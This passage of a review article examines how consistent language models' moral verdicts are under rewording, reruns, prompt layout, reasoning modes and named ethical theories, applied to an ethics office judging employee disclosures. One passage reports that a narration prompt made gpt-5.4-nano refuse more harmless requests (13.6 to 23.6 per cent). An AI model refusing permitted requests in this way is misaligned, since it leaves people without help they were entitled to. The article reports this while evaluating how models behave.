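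Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped most often (54 per cent), followed by "all at fault" (51), "self at fault" (30) and "other at fault" (9). This ordering is more reliable than the percentages, which don't match the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4 per cent. "Other at fault" was the original verdict in 56 per cent of cases, so the separate rates imply an overall rate of at least 18 per cent.

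Changing one sentence of a post can reverse the verdict. In one post, a man writes that his girlfriend often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, and she is upset because she feels judged. He ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models' verdicts were that no one was at fault, and the fourth was that the girlfriend was. Gemini then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", an edit meant to help him. After the edit, three of the four verdicts were that he was at fault. Claude's answer described him as "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5's described him as "judgmental and unsupportive". The verdicts on this post changed 26 times in all, and 24 of those changes reversed whether he was to blame.

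Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose this post as an illustration. Most are steadier, and 59 per cent of the dilemmas had no flips under the surface edits. Across all the posts, however, narrators' self-justifying sentences also backfired, raising the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points.

### Can reruns identify the fragile cases?

An unstable verdict on reruns predicts an unstable verdict under rewording, but only weakly. Even a weak link is of interest to an office because rerunning a case takes less work than writing eleven versions of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unaltered posts 15 times each. They computed normalised entropy, the measure of scatter introduced earlier, from runs 2 to 15, and counted flips under rewording against the verdict from run 1. They separated the runs because an odd verdict in a shared run would raise both the entropy and the flip count, creating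 a correlation even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

With this precaution, the correlation between scatter and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Squaring those figures shows that between 5 and 24 per cent of the variation in flips goes with variation in scatter. These held-out figures are preferable to the higher correlations in the abstract, 0.37 to 0.71, which appear there without an explanation of how they were obtained.

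Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that edits tip cases that were already ambiguous, but their fitted curves suggest that edits have a clearer effect on nearly unanimous ones. At an entropy of 0.4, a split of about nine runs to five, the curves predict a flip in 35 to 55 per cent of edited versions. Two unaltered runs of such a post would differ 46 per cent of the time anyway, so the edits have little detectable effect. At an entropy of 0.05, which is close to unanimity, unaltered runs would hardly ever differ, but the curves predict flips in 15 to 25 per cent of edited versions. An ethics office can use reruns to find disclosures that are in doubt from the start, but it can't assume that the others would survive a rewording.

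### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, studied a narrower change, the grammar of the proposal the model judges. They wrote 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, business, education, science, war and law. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a shop that would be easy to burgle. Each dilemma came with four proposals, and the model had to agree or disagree with each one separately, 30 times. They report on 23 models, but their total of 39,975 decisions includes three more that they dropped because too many replies were malformed.

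To compare the four proposals, the study counted every answer as endorsing or rejecting the underlying act. Agreeing that the repairman should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. The table shows the proposals for this dilemma and the percentage of answers that endorsed the act, averaged over all 14 dilemmas.

| Proposal | Endorsing answer | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
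|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery." | agree | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." | disagree | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store." | agree | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." | disagree | 97 | 61 | 49 |

For one model and one dilemma, the Syntactic Variation Index is the highest endorsement rate among the four proposals minus the lowest. If a model's answers count as endorsement in 3, 6, 12 and 24 of the 30 runs for each proposal, the rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, and the index is 0.70. A model that always endorses the act or always rejects it scores 0.

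The mean across models and dilemmas was 0.52. It was 0.81 for the small open models and 0.36 for both groups of commercial ones, but individual models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.71. Random variation can't explain scores of this size, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would average only about 0.19 with 30 runs per proposal.

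The four proposals are not equivalent, so the index does not measure inconsistency. "Should" and "should not" cover every option only if every act is either required or forbidden. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required will disagree both that the person should do it and that the person should not. That position is coherent, and probably right about most weekend jobs, but a model whose answers matched it would score 1, the worst possible result.

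The proposal about not saving the daughter is worse, because a person who opposes the robbery is supposed to agree with it but could easily balk at saying that parents should not save their child. This proposal had the highest endorsement rate in all three groups. Among the Chinese models, plain "should" and "should not" differ by only four points on average, and the daughter proposal produces most of the spread. These averages can hide individual models that moved in opposite directions.

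Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models react to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". If so, the models should disagree with the second proposal about as often as with the first, and with the fourth about as often as with the third. Their average disagreement rates were fairly close for the first pair (71 and 80 per cent) but far apart for the second (54 and 97 per cent), so something else must be involved, perhaps a general tendency to disagree. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models tended to answer "no" even when the reversed question was logically equivalent, while human participants did not.

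Elkins and Chun attribute the gap between small open models and commercial ones to the effort that companies put into alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. But their open models have only about one to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their "commercial" group includes DeepSeek and Kimi models that anyone can download. The comparison is therefore closer to small against large than to open against closed. An ethics office that wants to run its own model so that it can replay decisions exactly should be wary of very small ones, but these results are not a reason to avoid open-weight models in general.

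Elkins and Chun also used no system prompt, so the models had no policy to apply and no instructions for acts that are neither required nor forbidden. The ethics office's prompt includes a policy and covers such acts, since "allow" applies to a job that the employee is free to take or leave. We can't tell from the audit whether this would shrink the effect. Its results do suggest asking the model for one of the four verdicts instead of asking whether it agrees that an employee should not keep the job. The effect also differed greatly between topics. Grammar made almost no difference in a dilemma about patient confidentiality, but a dilemma that set a person's values against their income was among the four most affected, and it is uncomfortably close to a conflict of interest.

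### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found much more reassuring evidence that verdicts survive rewording. He put 100 short moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, three times each, with reasoning switched off and then on. The weights stayed the same, so any difference between modes should come from the switch or from chance. Ten of the scenarios appeared in two wordings. In both modes, every model kept its binary verdict on at least nine of the ten, and Qwen3.5 kept its verdict on all ten.

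Ten pairs are too few to estimate the survival rate precisely. A result of nine out of ten is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten to nine when they reasoned, but a change of one scenario each is not evidence that reasoning lowers the survival rate.

Switching reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Part of this is noise, since verdicts varied among the three identical runs on up to 7 per cent of scenarios. Claude wrote an average of only 33 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so Claude's stability is weak evidence of how it would behave if it reasoned at length. Gemini has no true "off" setting, so Madur compared its minimal level with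 its low one.

Another group of scenarios presented ten stories in three versions each, changing only a personal attribute such as nationality, religion, age or occupation. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave at least one version a different verdict in three of the ten stories, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 in two, and Claude and Gemini in one. With reasoning, each model did so in only one. This is encouraging, but even DeepSeek's improvement, the largest, was a difference of only two stories. This may be the most important kind of rewording for an ethics office, because an employee's religion should never affect whether a weekend job is a conflict of interest.

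Much of the difference between Madur's 90 to 100 per cent consistency and the flip rates on the Reddit posts comes from how the two studies count changes. Madur allowed two verdicts, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five. If only reversals of blame count as flips, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's overall flip rate falls from 12.4 per cent to about 7 per cent. Roughly 93 per cent of verdicts then count as unchanged, which is within Madur's range.

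The cases differ as well. Madur wrote his own scenarios, many based on textbook dilemmas that are almost certainly in the models' training data. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100. People post on the forum because they are unsure whether they did wrong, and their accounts are at least 1,000 characters long. Real disclosures probably fall between the two. Most are routine, but those that reach an appeal will look more like the Reddit posts.

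The negation audit also allowed only two verdicts, so the number of verdicts cannot explain its results. Its rewordings changed the meaning of the proposals, and its index reports the largest gap among four wordings, which is bound to look worse than an average. Gemini 3 Flash did well in both studies, with an index of zero in the audit and nine pairs out of ten in the other. Newer models may well be steadier than those in the Reddit study, which date from 2024 and 2025, but none of the three studies compared generations on the same cases. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 on the index, worse than the older GPT-5.1.

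### Which edits ought to change a verdict?

A flip is a fault only if the edit gave the model no reason to change its verdict. The persuasion cues often gave one. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" admits repeated misconduct, which usually counts for more than a single lapse. "They've done this kind of thing before" is a new allegation against the other party. Even "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is some evidence, though the narrator chose whom to ask. The 10.8 per cent flip rate for persuasion cues therefore reflects both reasonable updating and susceptibility to rhetoric, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge.

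The direction of the flips helps to separate the two. When the added sentence counted against the narrator, reversals went towards blame 1,931 times and away from it 601 times, which is roughly what a model that weighed evidence would do. When the added sentence favoured the narrator, reversals still went towards blame more often, by 1,404 to 938. A sceptical judge who ignored a self-serving remark would leave the verdict unchanged. One defence of the models is that a man who is sure he did nothing wrong is less considerate than one who asks, and that his attitude is part of what the forum judges. That defence has some force for the caffeine post, but it would have much less in the ethics office, where the policy concerns the employee's interests rather than their attitude.

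Changing the point of view is harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that it can alter how deliberate an act seems, or how close the people are. A first-person account also comes from someone with a stake in the outcome, while a neutral third-person summary reads like established fact, so a careful reader might trust the summary more. The office can avoid the problem by collecting every disclosure on the same form, with separate fields for the employer, the duties, the hours and any dealings with the company.

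Some tests deliberately change the facts of the case. The Ethical Robustness Testing System (Chaudhari, 2026, *ERTS*) describes each option in a dilemma with scores between 0 and 1 on up to 22 variables, such as harm to others, discrimination and transparency. It then shifts the scores, by up to 0.5 on any one variable, and checks whether the decision changes. Chaudhari counts a changed decision as a failure. But if an option's discrimination score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, that option has become worse, and a model that switches to the alternative may be judging well.

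Chaudhari tested two language models. The small Llama-3.2-1B failed 55 of 250 tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed none. Chaudhari acknowledges that Gemini may have been partly ignoring the numbers. If so, its perfect score is no more reassuring than that of a model that ignores the office's policy.

An auditor can avoid this confusion by writing down the correct response to each edit before running anything. In the purchasing officer's disclosure, swapping in synonyms should not change the verdict, and neither should adding "I honestly see no problem with this". "My manager has approved it" is a factual claim that somebody has to verify, so the model could sensibly move from "refuse" to "refer", but not to "allow". If the disclosure is edited to say that the small firm stopped supplying the company last year, the main reason for refusing is gone, and a model that still refuses has failed the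 test.

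## Which prompt structures make verdicts steadier?

Researchers have not shown that any prompt structure makes moral verdicts more repeatable. They have shown that changing the structure often changes the verdict, that worked examples can bring verdicts closer to the ones people gave, and that prompts can make a model explain its reasons more fully. But a prompt may raise agreement with human labels and leave the verdicts as variable as before, and a model may name everyone affected by a decision and still reach a different verdict on the next run.

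A structured prompt specifies steps, criteria, rules or an output format for making a judgement. The ethics office's prompt is structured because it sets four possible verdicts and requires an explanation after the verdict. Some choices made in writing it, such as putting the verdict first, have nothing to do with the office's policy.

### Four layouts for one question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested such choices on 1,200 of their texts, 100 of them unedited Reddit posts and the rest reworded versions. Their original layout put the instructions and the post in one message, and the model gave its verdict first, then a one-paragraph explanation. The explanation-first layout put the explanation before the verdict. The system-prompt layout moved the instructions into the system prompt and left only the post in the user's message. The unstructured layout dropped the instructions, so the model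 just replied to the post, and another model sorted the reply into one of the five verdict categories. The four models from the rewording study judged every text under each of the three new layouts, for a total of 14,400 evaluations.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts on the unedited posts that differed from the verdict under the original layout.

| Model | Explanation first | System prompt | Unstructured |
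|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

The explanation-first and system-prompt layouts also disagreed with each other on 28 per cent of verdicts. Each model's figures come from only 100 posts, so GPT-4.1's 39 per cent could reflect a true rate of about 30 to 49 per cent, and Claude's 11 per cent a rate of about 6 to 19. The two models still clearly differ. Moving the instructions changed GPT-4.1's verdicts the most, even though it had the lowest noise floor of the four models. An office that only reran its existing prompt would have picked it as the steadiest.

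These flip rates are probably higher than an ordinary mix of posts would produce. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected the texts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts fell equally into four categories. The stable verdict "other at fault" dominates their full collection, so this selection gave extra weight to cases whose verdicts change easily. It probably also raised the noise floor, and Claude's 11 and 13 per cent may not be far above it. The abstract's claim that layout dominates all other factors rests on an unequal comparison between this balanced sample and rewordings of the full collection.

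Another problem with the system-prompt figure of 22.5 per cent is that it measures a change of position together with small changes of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical in both positions, but the versions they print differ. The system-prompt version shortens the definitions of the verdicts, dropping, for example, the remark that nobody needs to be held accountable when no one is at fault. It also spells out an output format that the printed original leaves out.

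The 55 per cent for unstructured prompts is the least certain figure, because it depends on how well the sorting model classified free-form advice. In a check on 59 replies, that model agreed with one human rater on 47.5 per cent and with the other on 55.9 per cent, while the two raters agreed with each other on 67.8 per cent. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, but some of the apparent flips must be sorting errors. The model and the raters agreed much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator, a simpler question, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90. The finding that models blamed narrators much less often when not asked for a judgement is therefore fairly safe. "Self at fault" fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent of verdicts.

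### What a fixed layout settles

If the office uses one layout for every disclosure, differences in layout can't cause two employees to receive different verdicts. This makes the process fairer and takes no extra work. But the choice of layout still affects the verdicts. The system-prompt layout put the fault on one side alone in 78.8 per cent of judgements, compared with 71.0 per cent for the verdict-first layout and 67.2 per cent for explanation-first. If the same pattern held for disclosures, an explanation-first prompt would give more employees a conditional approval and fewer an outright "allow" or "refuse".

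The verdict-first layout, which the ethics office uses, was also the harshest on narrators. Across all layouts, changes that affected whether the narrator was to blame cleared the narrator 1,715 times and blamed them 395 times. Part of this imbalance may come from the selection of texts, which favoured posts where GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator under the verdict-first layout. Still, the purchasing officer could fairly ask why the office chose this layout, and the fact that it has always used the same one would only partly answer the question.

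The experiment doesn't show which layout gives the steadiest verdicts. A flip between two layouts shows that the verdict depends on the layout, but either layout might still give the same verdict on every rerun. Explanation-first prompts let the written reasons influence the verdict, which could anchor it to the policy but could also make it vary with the reasons the model writes on each run. Settling this would require rerunning and rewording the same cases within each layout. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had reworded texts under every layout, but they report how far each layout departs from the original one, not how many verdicts the rewordings flipped within each layout.

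### Does reasoning reduce the dependence on layout?

Reasoning models, which work through a dilemma at length, also change their verdicts when the instructions move. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them on the same 1,200 texts and report an overall flip rate of 19.4 per cent, not much lower than the 22 to 28 per cent between structured layouts for ordinary models. It is unclear exactly which comparisons this rate covers, so their agreement figures are more useful. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each model reached the same verdict under all three structured layouts.

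| Company | Ordinary model | Agreement | Reasoning model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6 | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6 | QwQ-32B | 64.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | o3-mini | 78.4 |

Only the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs share a base model, and their gains of 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points could be due to chance. OpenAI's gain is much larger, but GPT-4.1 and o3-mini differ in far more than reasoning, and selecting the texts by GPT-4.1's own verdicts put that model at a disadvantage. On these figures, an office could reasonably prefer o3-mini to the other seven models without knowing what made it steadier. All eight models are now old. The newer models Madur tested kept nearly all their verdicts under rewording, with and without reasoning, but he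 didn't vary the layout.

The amount of reasoning may also affect verdicts. In a pilot with 20 scenarios, o3-mini gave the same verdict at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 17. Some of the differences on the other three may be noise, but the result is a reason to set the effort level explicitly, since the provider can change the default.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a model search the working text for signs of re-checking, such as reconsidering a first impression or building the best case for the other side. When a scenario prompted re-checking under all three layouts, the verdicts agreed across layouts only 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when there was none. Hard cases seem to produce both the re-checking and the disagreement, since different models tended to re-check the same scenarios. The re-checking itself probably didn't cause the disagreement. The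 measure isn't ready for an office to use in deciding which cases to refer, because the paper's main text reports re-checking in 46 per cent of the working texts and an appendix reports it in 86 per cent.

### Worked examples, plans and second thoughts

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of prompt structures on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model. It lists 11 strategies but reports results for ten. It ran each case once at temperature zero, so it measures accuracy and robustness but not repeatability.

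A zero-shot prompt, the simplest strategy, states only the task and the answer format. A few-shot prompt adds five solved cases, with or without a sentence or two of reasons for each. Role prompting tells the model what kind of judge it is and what it should value. Plan-and-solve prompting has the model list criteria in one request, such as the severity of the harm and the person's intent, and apply them to the case in a second. A value-grounded prompt has the model weigh the case against named values, such as security and conformity, before it decides. First-principles prompting asks for the observable facts, the norms that apply to them, and a deduction.

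The two longest procedures take several turns. In self-correction, the model answers, looks for omissions or inconsistencies, and revises its answer if it finds any. In the thought experiment, the model raises questions about the case, answers them, drafts three summaries of what is at stake, picks the best, and then decides.

Thomas and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with human labels. The ETHICS dataset contains short scenarios labelled acceptable or unacceptable, while Scruples contains longer Reddit dilemmas with five possible verdicts. To test robustness, they made a minimal edit to each of 200 ETHICS scenarios. Half of the edits should reverse the label and half should leave it unchanged. The table averages the four models' results, and its third column gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original scenarios to the edited ones.

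| Strategy | ETHICS accuracy (%) | Scruples accuracy (%) | Fall after edits | Tokens per ETHICS case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 92 | 47 | 4.5 | 179 |
| Few-shot | 93 | 54 | 4.5 | 369 |
| Few-shot with reasons | 93 | 59 | 5.8 | 563 |
| Role prompting | 92 | 56 | 5.0 | 259 |
| Plan-and-solve | 92 | 52 | 4.6 | 804 |
| First principles | 90 | 55 | 4.4 | 560 |
| Value-grounded | 88 | 53 | 6.4 | 1,354 |
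| Self-correction | 79 | 42 | 7.2 | 4,194 |
| Thought experiment | 82 | 29 | 11.4 | 13,775 |

Examples helped most where the verdict categories were hard to tell apart. On Scruples, five examples with reasons raised average accuracy from 47 to 59 per cent, and Gemini's from 35 to 60. They made almost no difference on the easier two-way choice. The examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, which Thomas and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the gain. An ethics office that used its own past decisions as examples would be in a similar position. The model would learn where the office draws the line between "allow" and "allow with conditions", along with any mistakes in those decisions.

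When the Scruples examples covered only two of the five verdicts, Claude's accuracy fell by 2.7 points. An office that puts examples in its prompts should therefore include at least one for each of its four verdicts.

Examples did not consistently improve moral stability in *ProMoral-Bench*, although its abstract claims they did. Few-shot and zero-shot prompts both lost an average of 4.5 percentage points after the edits. Examples reduced the loss for GPT-4.1 and Claude but increased it for Gemini and DeepSeek. Adding reasons to the examples made the average loss slightly larger. One percentage point is only two scenarios per model, so none of the shorter strategies has a clear lead over the others. Thomas and colleagues also report that a different wording of "think step by step" doubled GPT-4.1's loss from two points to four, which reflects two more correct answers on the original scenarios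 and two fewer on the edited ones.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't measure how often verdicts flip. It combines verdicts that changed when they should have stayed the same with verdicts that stayed the same when they should have changed. And if an edit caused ten new mistakes and removed ten old ones, accuracy would not change, even though twenty answers had switched between right and wrong.

Only the multi-turn procedures stand out, because they perform worse. Self-correction cut Claude's accuracy on ETHICS from 94 to 73 per cent and used, on average, more than 20 times as many tokens as a zero-shot prompt. With self-correction, the average fall in accuracy after the edits looks moderate only because Claude's rose from 65 to 74 per cent. Thomas and colleagues attribute this rise to a poor starting point, not to robustness. The other three models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The thought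 experiment reduced accuracy even more on Scruples, where Gemini scored 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among five verdicts.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the moral question as their own text accumulates. Another likely cause is that asking a model to look for faults encourages it to find some, even in a correct answer. An officer in the ethics office who dislikes a verdict and replies "are you sure?" is using a crude form of self-correction, and there is no more reason to trust the revised answer than the first.

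### Naming the values

Compared with a zero-shot prompt, value-grounded prompts lowered all four models' accuracy on the short ETHICS scenarios and raised it on the longer Scruples dilemmas. A plausible explanation is that a list of values helps when a story contains several competing considerations but hurts accuracy when the answer is obvious.

The strategy comes from *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025), an EMNLP paper that compared value-grounded prompts on 12 open models. It reported that explicit moral structure improved accuracy. Like the scores in *ProMoral-Bench*, accuracy here measures agreement with labels, not whether a second run would give the same verdicts.

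The values named in a prompt also influence the answer. When Thomas and colleagues replaced "conformity" with "self-direction" in Claude's value-grounded prompt, the model's accuracy on Scruples fell from 60.7 to 54.1 per cent. An ethics office that names values in its prompt is making policy, so the people who approve its conflict-of-interest policy should approve those values too.

### Making the reasons more complete

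In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) set out to improve the model's written reasoning rather than its verdict. Their system prompt has the model write its reasoning in the first person, in five sections. The model describes a protagonist and what that person knows, lists everyone with a stake in the decision, follows each option at least two steps into the future, states what remains uncertain, and then commits to a decision. In the bookkeeping case, it would have to list rival packaging suppliers as well as the purchasing officer, and state that it is uncertain whether the officer sets the prices.

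The narration prompt was tested on 100 everyday dilemmas with gpt-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, with 5 or 20 runs per dilemma at temperature 1. Other models counted the affected parties and the expressions of uncertainty in each answer. With a standard instruction to think step by step, 15 to 31 per cent of answers named at most one affected party, and 50 to 72 per cent expressed no uncertainty. With the narration prompt, only 0 to 1.2 per cent named at most one affected party, and 0.8 to 24.5 per cent expressed no uncertainty.

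Most narration answers were five to seven times as long as the standard ones, and a longer answer has more room for both. Cooper and Velásquez therefore tested a verbose prompt that told the model to think in detail, explore every relevant perspective and state its uncertainty before deciding. They based its maximum length on the narration answers, but this didn't guarantee equal lengths, and Grok's verbose answers were longer than its narration ones.

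The verbose prompt accounted for most of the effect. With it, at most 3 per cent of answers named only one party, and at most 14 per cent expressed no uncertainty. On the two Claude models, 0 and 4 per cent of answers expressed no uncertainty, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for narration in the main experiment.

Narration answers still named more parties than verbose ones. Cooper and Velásquez measure the difference with Cliff's delta, which pairs every narration answer with every verbose one. Delta is the share of pairs in which the narration answer scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, so it runs from −1 to +1. For the number of parties, delta was between +0.79 and +0.90 for three models and +0.14 for Grok. Cooper and Velásquez claim in their abstract that narration had a similar advantage for uncertainty on three models, but their detailed results show it on only two,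 gpt-5.4-nano (+0.93) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.65). The advantage was slight for Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.13), and the verbose prompt did better for Grok (−0.44).

When Cooper and Velásquez instead compared narration with the standard prompt and adjusted for response length, the effect remained for gpt-5.4-nano and Grok but disappeared for both Claude models. The Claude models wrote more under narration but named parties and doubts at the same rate as under the standard prompt.

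In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleting the prompt's instruction about uncertainty removed most of the stated uncertainty and changed little else. Deleting the instruction about stakeholders reduced the number of parties mentioned. That the model includes what the prompt requests is useful to a reviewer who wants every file to address the same points, but it is not evidence that those points influenced the verdict.

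An office can get most of the benefit of narration from a shorter prompt. Cooper and Velásquez had a model revise a plain prompt, and the result was a one-paragraph request for the affected parties, the uncertainties and a judgement in under 450 words. On 30 new dilemmas with gpt-5.4-nano, the answers averaged 620 tokens, compared with 1,440 for narration. They listed an average of 4.0 affected parties instead of 5.5, and almost as many uncertainties. For a few hundred disclosures a year, the saving in computing costs is trivial, but shorter answers save the ethics officer reading time.

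When the model reasons at length before giving its verdict, the answer may also reach its length limit before the verdict appears. This happened to narration answers in one of Cooper and Velásquez's safety tests. The office's software should treat such an answer as having no verdict and should never infer one from the unfinished reasoning.

### Does narration make decisions more repeatable?

Cooper and Velásquez say in a single sentence of their ethics statement that narration lowers decision entropy per scenario, meaning that decisions vary less between runs. This claim matters most for an audit, but the main results contain no entropy figures, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

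Less scatter would not necessarily be an improvement, because a prompt can make decisions more uniform by pushing them all in one direction. Narration appears to push gpt-5.4-nano toward refusal. On 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, it refused 13.6 per cent with the standard prompt and 23.6 per cent with narration. The other three models hardly changed.

Cooper and Velásquez also built a debate in which a model plays three people with conflicting interests. When the three could only choose from a fixed list of actions, debate alone led them to full agreement only 6 per cent of the time. When another model acted as moderator and wrote a proposal addressing their objections, all three accepted it in 78 of 82 debates. However, the three were copies of one model, agreeing to a text written to satisfy them. A second debate on the same case might produce a different proposal that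 is also accepted unanimously, so a high consensus rate doesn't show that a rerun would give the same verdict.

Changes by the provider, like the one Himmelreich suspected, can also distort a comparison of prompts. When Cooper and Velásquez ran their standard prompt on gpt-5.4-nano a day after the main experiment, the previously common omissions appeared in none of the test batches. They suspect that the provider had updated the service. If they had run the two prompts on different days, they could have mistaken such an update for an effect of the prompt.

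An office can use its own past cases to test which of two prompt structures is steadier. It could run 50 disclosures ten times under each prompt, for 1,000 runs in total, alternating between the prompts so that any change in the service affects both equally. The steadier prompt is the one under which fewer disclosures receive more than one verdict. The office should then repeat the test with reworded disclosures. It should also list the disclosures whose majority verdict differs between the two prompts, for an ethics officer to decide.

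## Can a prompt hold a model to one ethical theory or one code of rules?

Naming an ethical theory or a code of rules in a prompt can change a model's answers, but it doesn't ensure that the model interprets it consistently. An ethics office might want that consistency so that it could tell every employee it had applied the same standard. The evidence on theories is thin, and the most direct study has serious flaws. The evidence on codes of rules is much stronger, and it matters to any office that plans to put its whole code of conduct in the system prompt.

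### Contradictions within one theory

Deontology judges acts by whether they follow duties and rules, utilitarianism by their consequences for everyone's well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express. A deontologist might ask whether the purchasing officer's bookkeeping job breaks a duty of loyalty, a utilitarian whether it is likely to leave anyone worse off, and a virtue ethicist whether an honest employee would take it.

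Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves when the theory stays the same. They wrote four scenarios. In the first, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library system that must divide its funds between busy and quiet branches, a hospital director who can pay for either children's palliative care or a screening clinic, and a manager whose company's policy requires firing a remorseful employee.

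Each scenario came with three prompts per theory. Every prompt described the scenario, added a sentence in the theory's vocabulary, and ended with "Is this morally correct?" Three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered each of the 36 prompts once. Human annotators and software built on Gemini then translated the answers into modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For each scenario and theory, Nokhiz and her co-authors compared each model's three answers in pairs and counted the pairs that contained a contradiction.

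One contradiction concerns the ethics of Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist. In its first answer about the woman with dementia, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie. In its third, it wrote that Kantian deontology takes account of diminished autonomy, so a duty to preserve the woman's dignity can override strict truth-telling. Let $K$ mean that Kantian ethics applies, $D$ that the woman lacks the capacity to understand, $R$ that her child preserves her dignity, and $L$ that her child tells the comforting lie. With $F$ for forbidden, $O$ for obligatory and $P$ for permitted, the two answers become

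$$K \rightarrow F(L)$$

$$(K \wedge D \wedge O(R)) \rightarrow P(L)$$

If $K$, $D$ and $O(R)$ are all true, the lie is both forbidden and permitted.

Yet both answers concluded that the lie was defensible. An auditor who compared only the verdicts would have missed the contradiction, which is about what Kant's theory implies. The contradiction also depends on the translation, which used one symbol for both a "strict" Kantian ethic and Kantian deontology in general. Philosophers distinguish the two. Kant argued against lying even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and many later Kantians reject that conclusion. The example still shows why a theory's name is a poor instruction, since GPT-OSS-20B used a different version of Kant's theory when the question changed.

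The table gives the number of contradictory pairs, out of nine for each scenario and theory.

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissal | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. That figure comes from the top left cell, where seven of nine pairs were contradictory. The rate over the whole study was about 18 per cent (19 of 108 pairs).

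Three of those seven pairs are hardly contradictions. In Llama's first answer, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences; in the second, on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term; and in the third, on motivations and the mother's needs. The translation replaced "depends on" with "if and only if", which turned three vague answers into three incompatible definitions of what is right.

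The method also missed a reversal that any auditor would count. Under the deontological library prompts, Llama favoured the busy branches in its first answer, an even distribution in its second, and the busy branches again in its third, but the study reports no contradictions there. The study also presents two of Llama's answers about the dismissal as an example of inconsistency under virtue ethics, but its results show no contradictions for Llama in the dismissal case under that theory.

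The wording of the prompts may explain some of the remaining contradictions. In one dementia prompt, "Is this morally correct?" refers to lying, and in another it refers to telling the truth, so opposite answers would be consistent. The added sentences are also arguments, and they sometimes support opposite answers. One virtue-ethics prompt praised leniency towards the employee as mercy, while another praised dismissal as professional integrity. A model that gives some weight to each argument isn't necessarily incoherent. Nokhiz and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't compare their 18 per cent with how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

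The study's biggest limit for an ethics office is that none of its prompts specified which theory to apply. The researchers avoided naming theories so they wouldn't steer the models, and GPT-OSS-20B often answered by surveying several. The study therefore can't show how a model would respond to an instruction to "judge this only by its consequences".

### Stating the theory, or training it in

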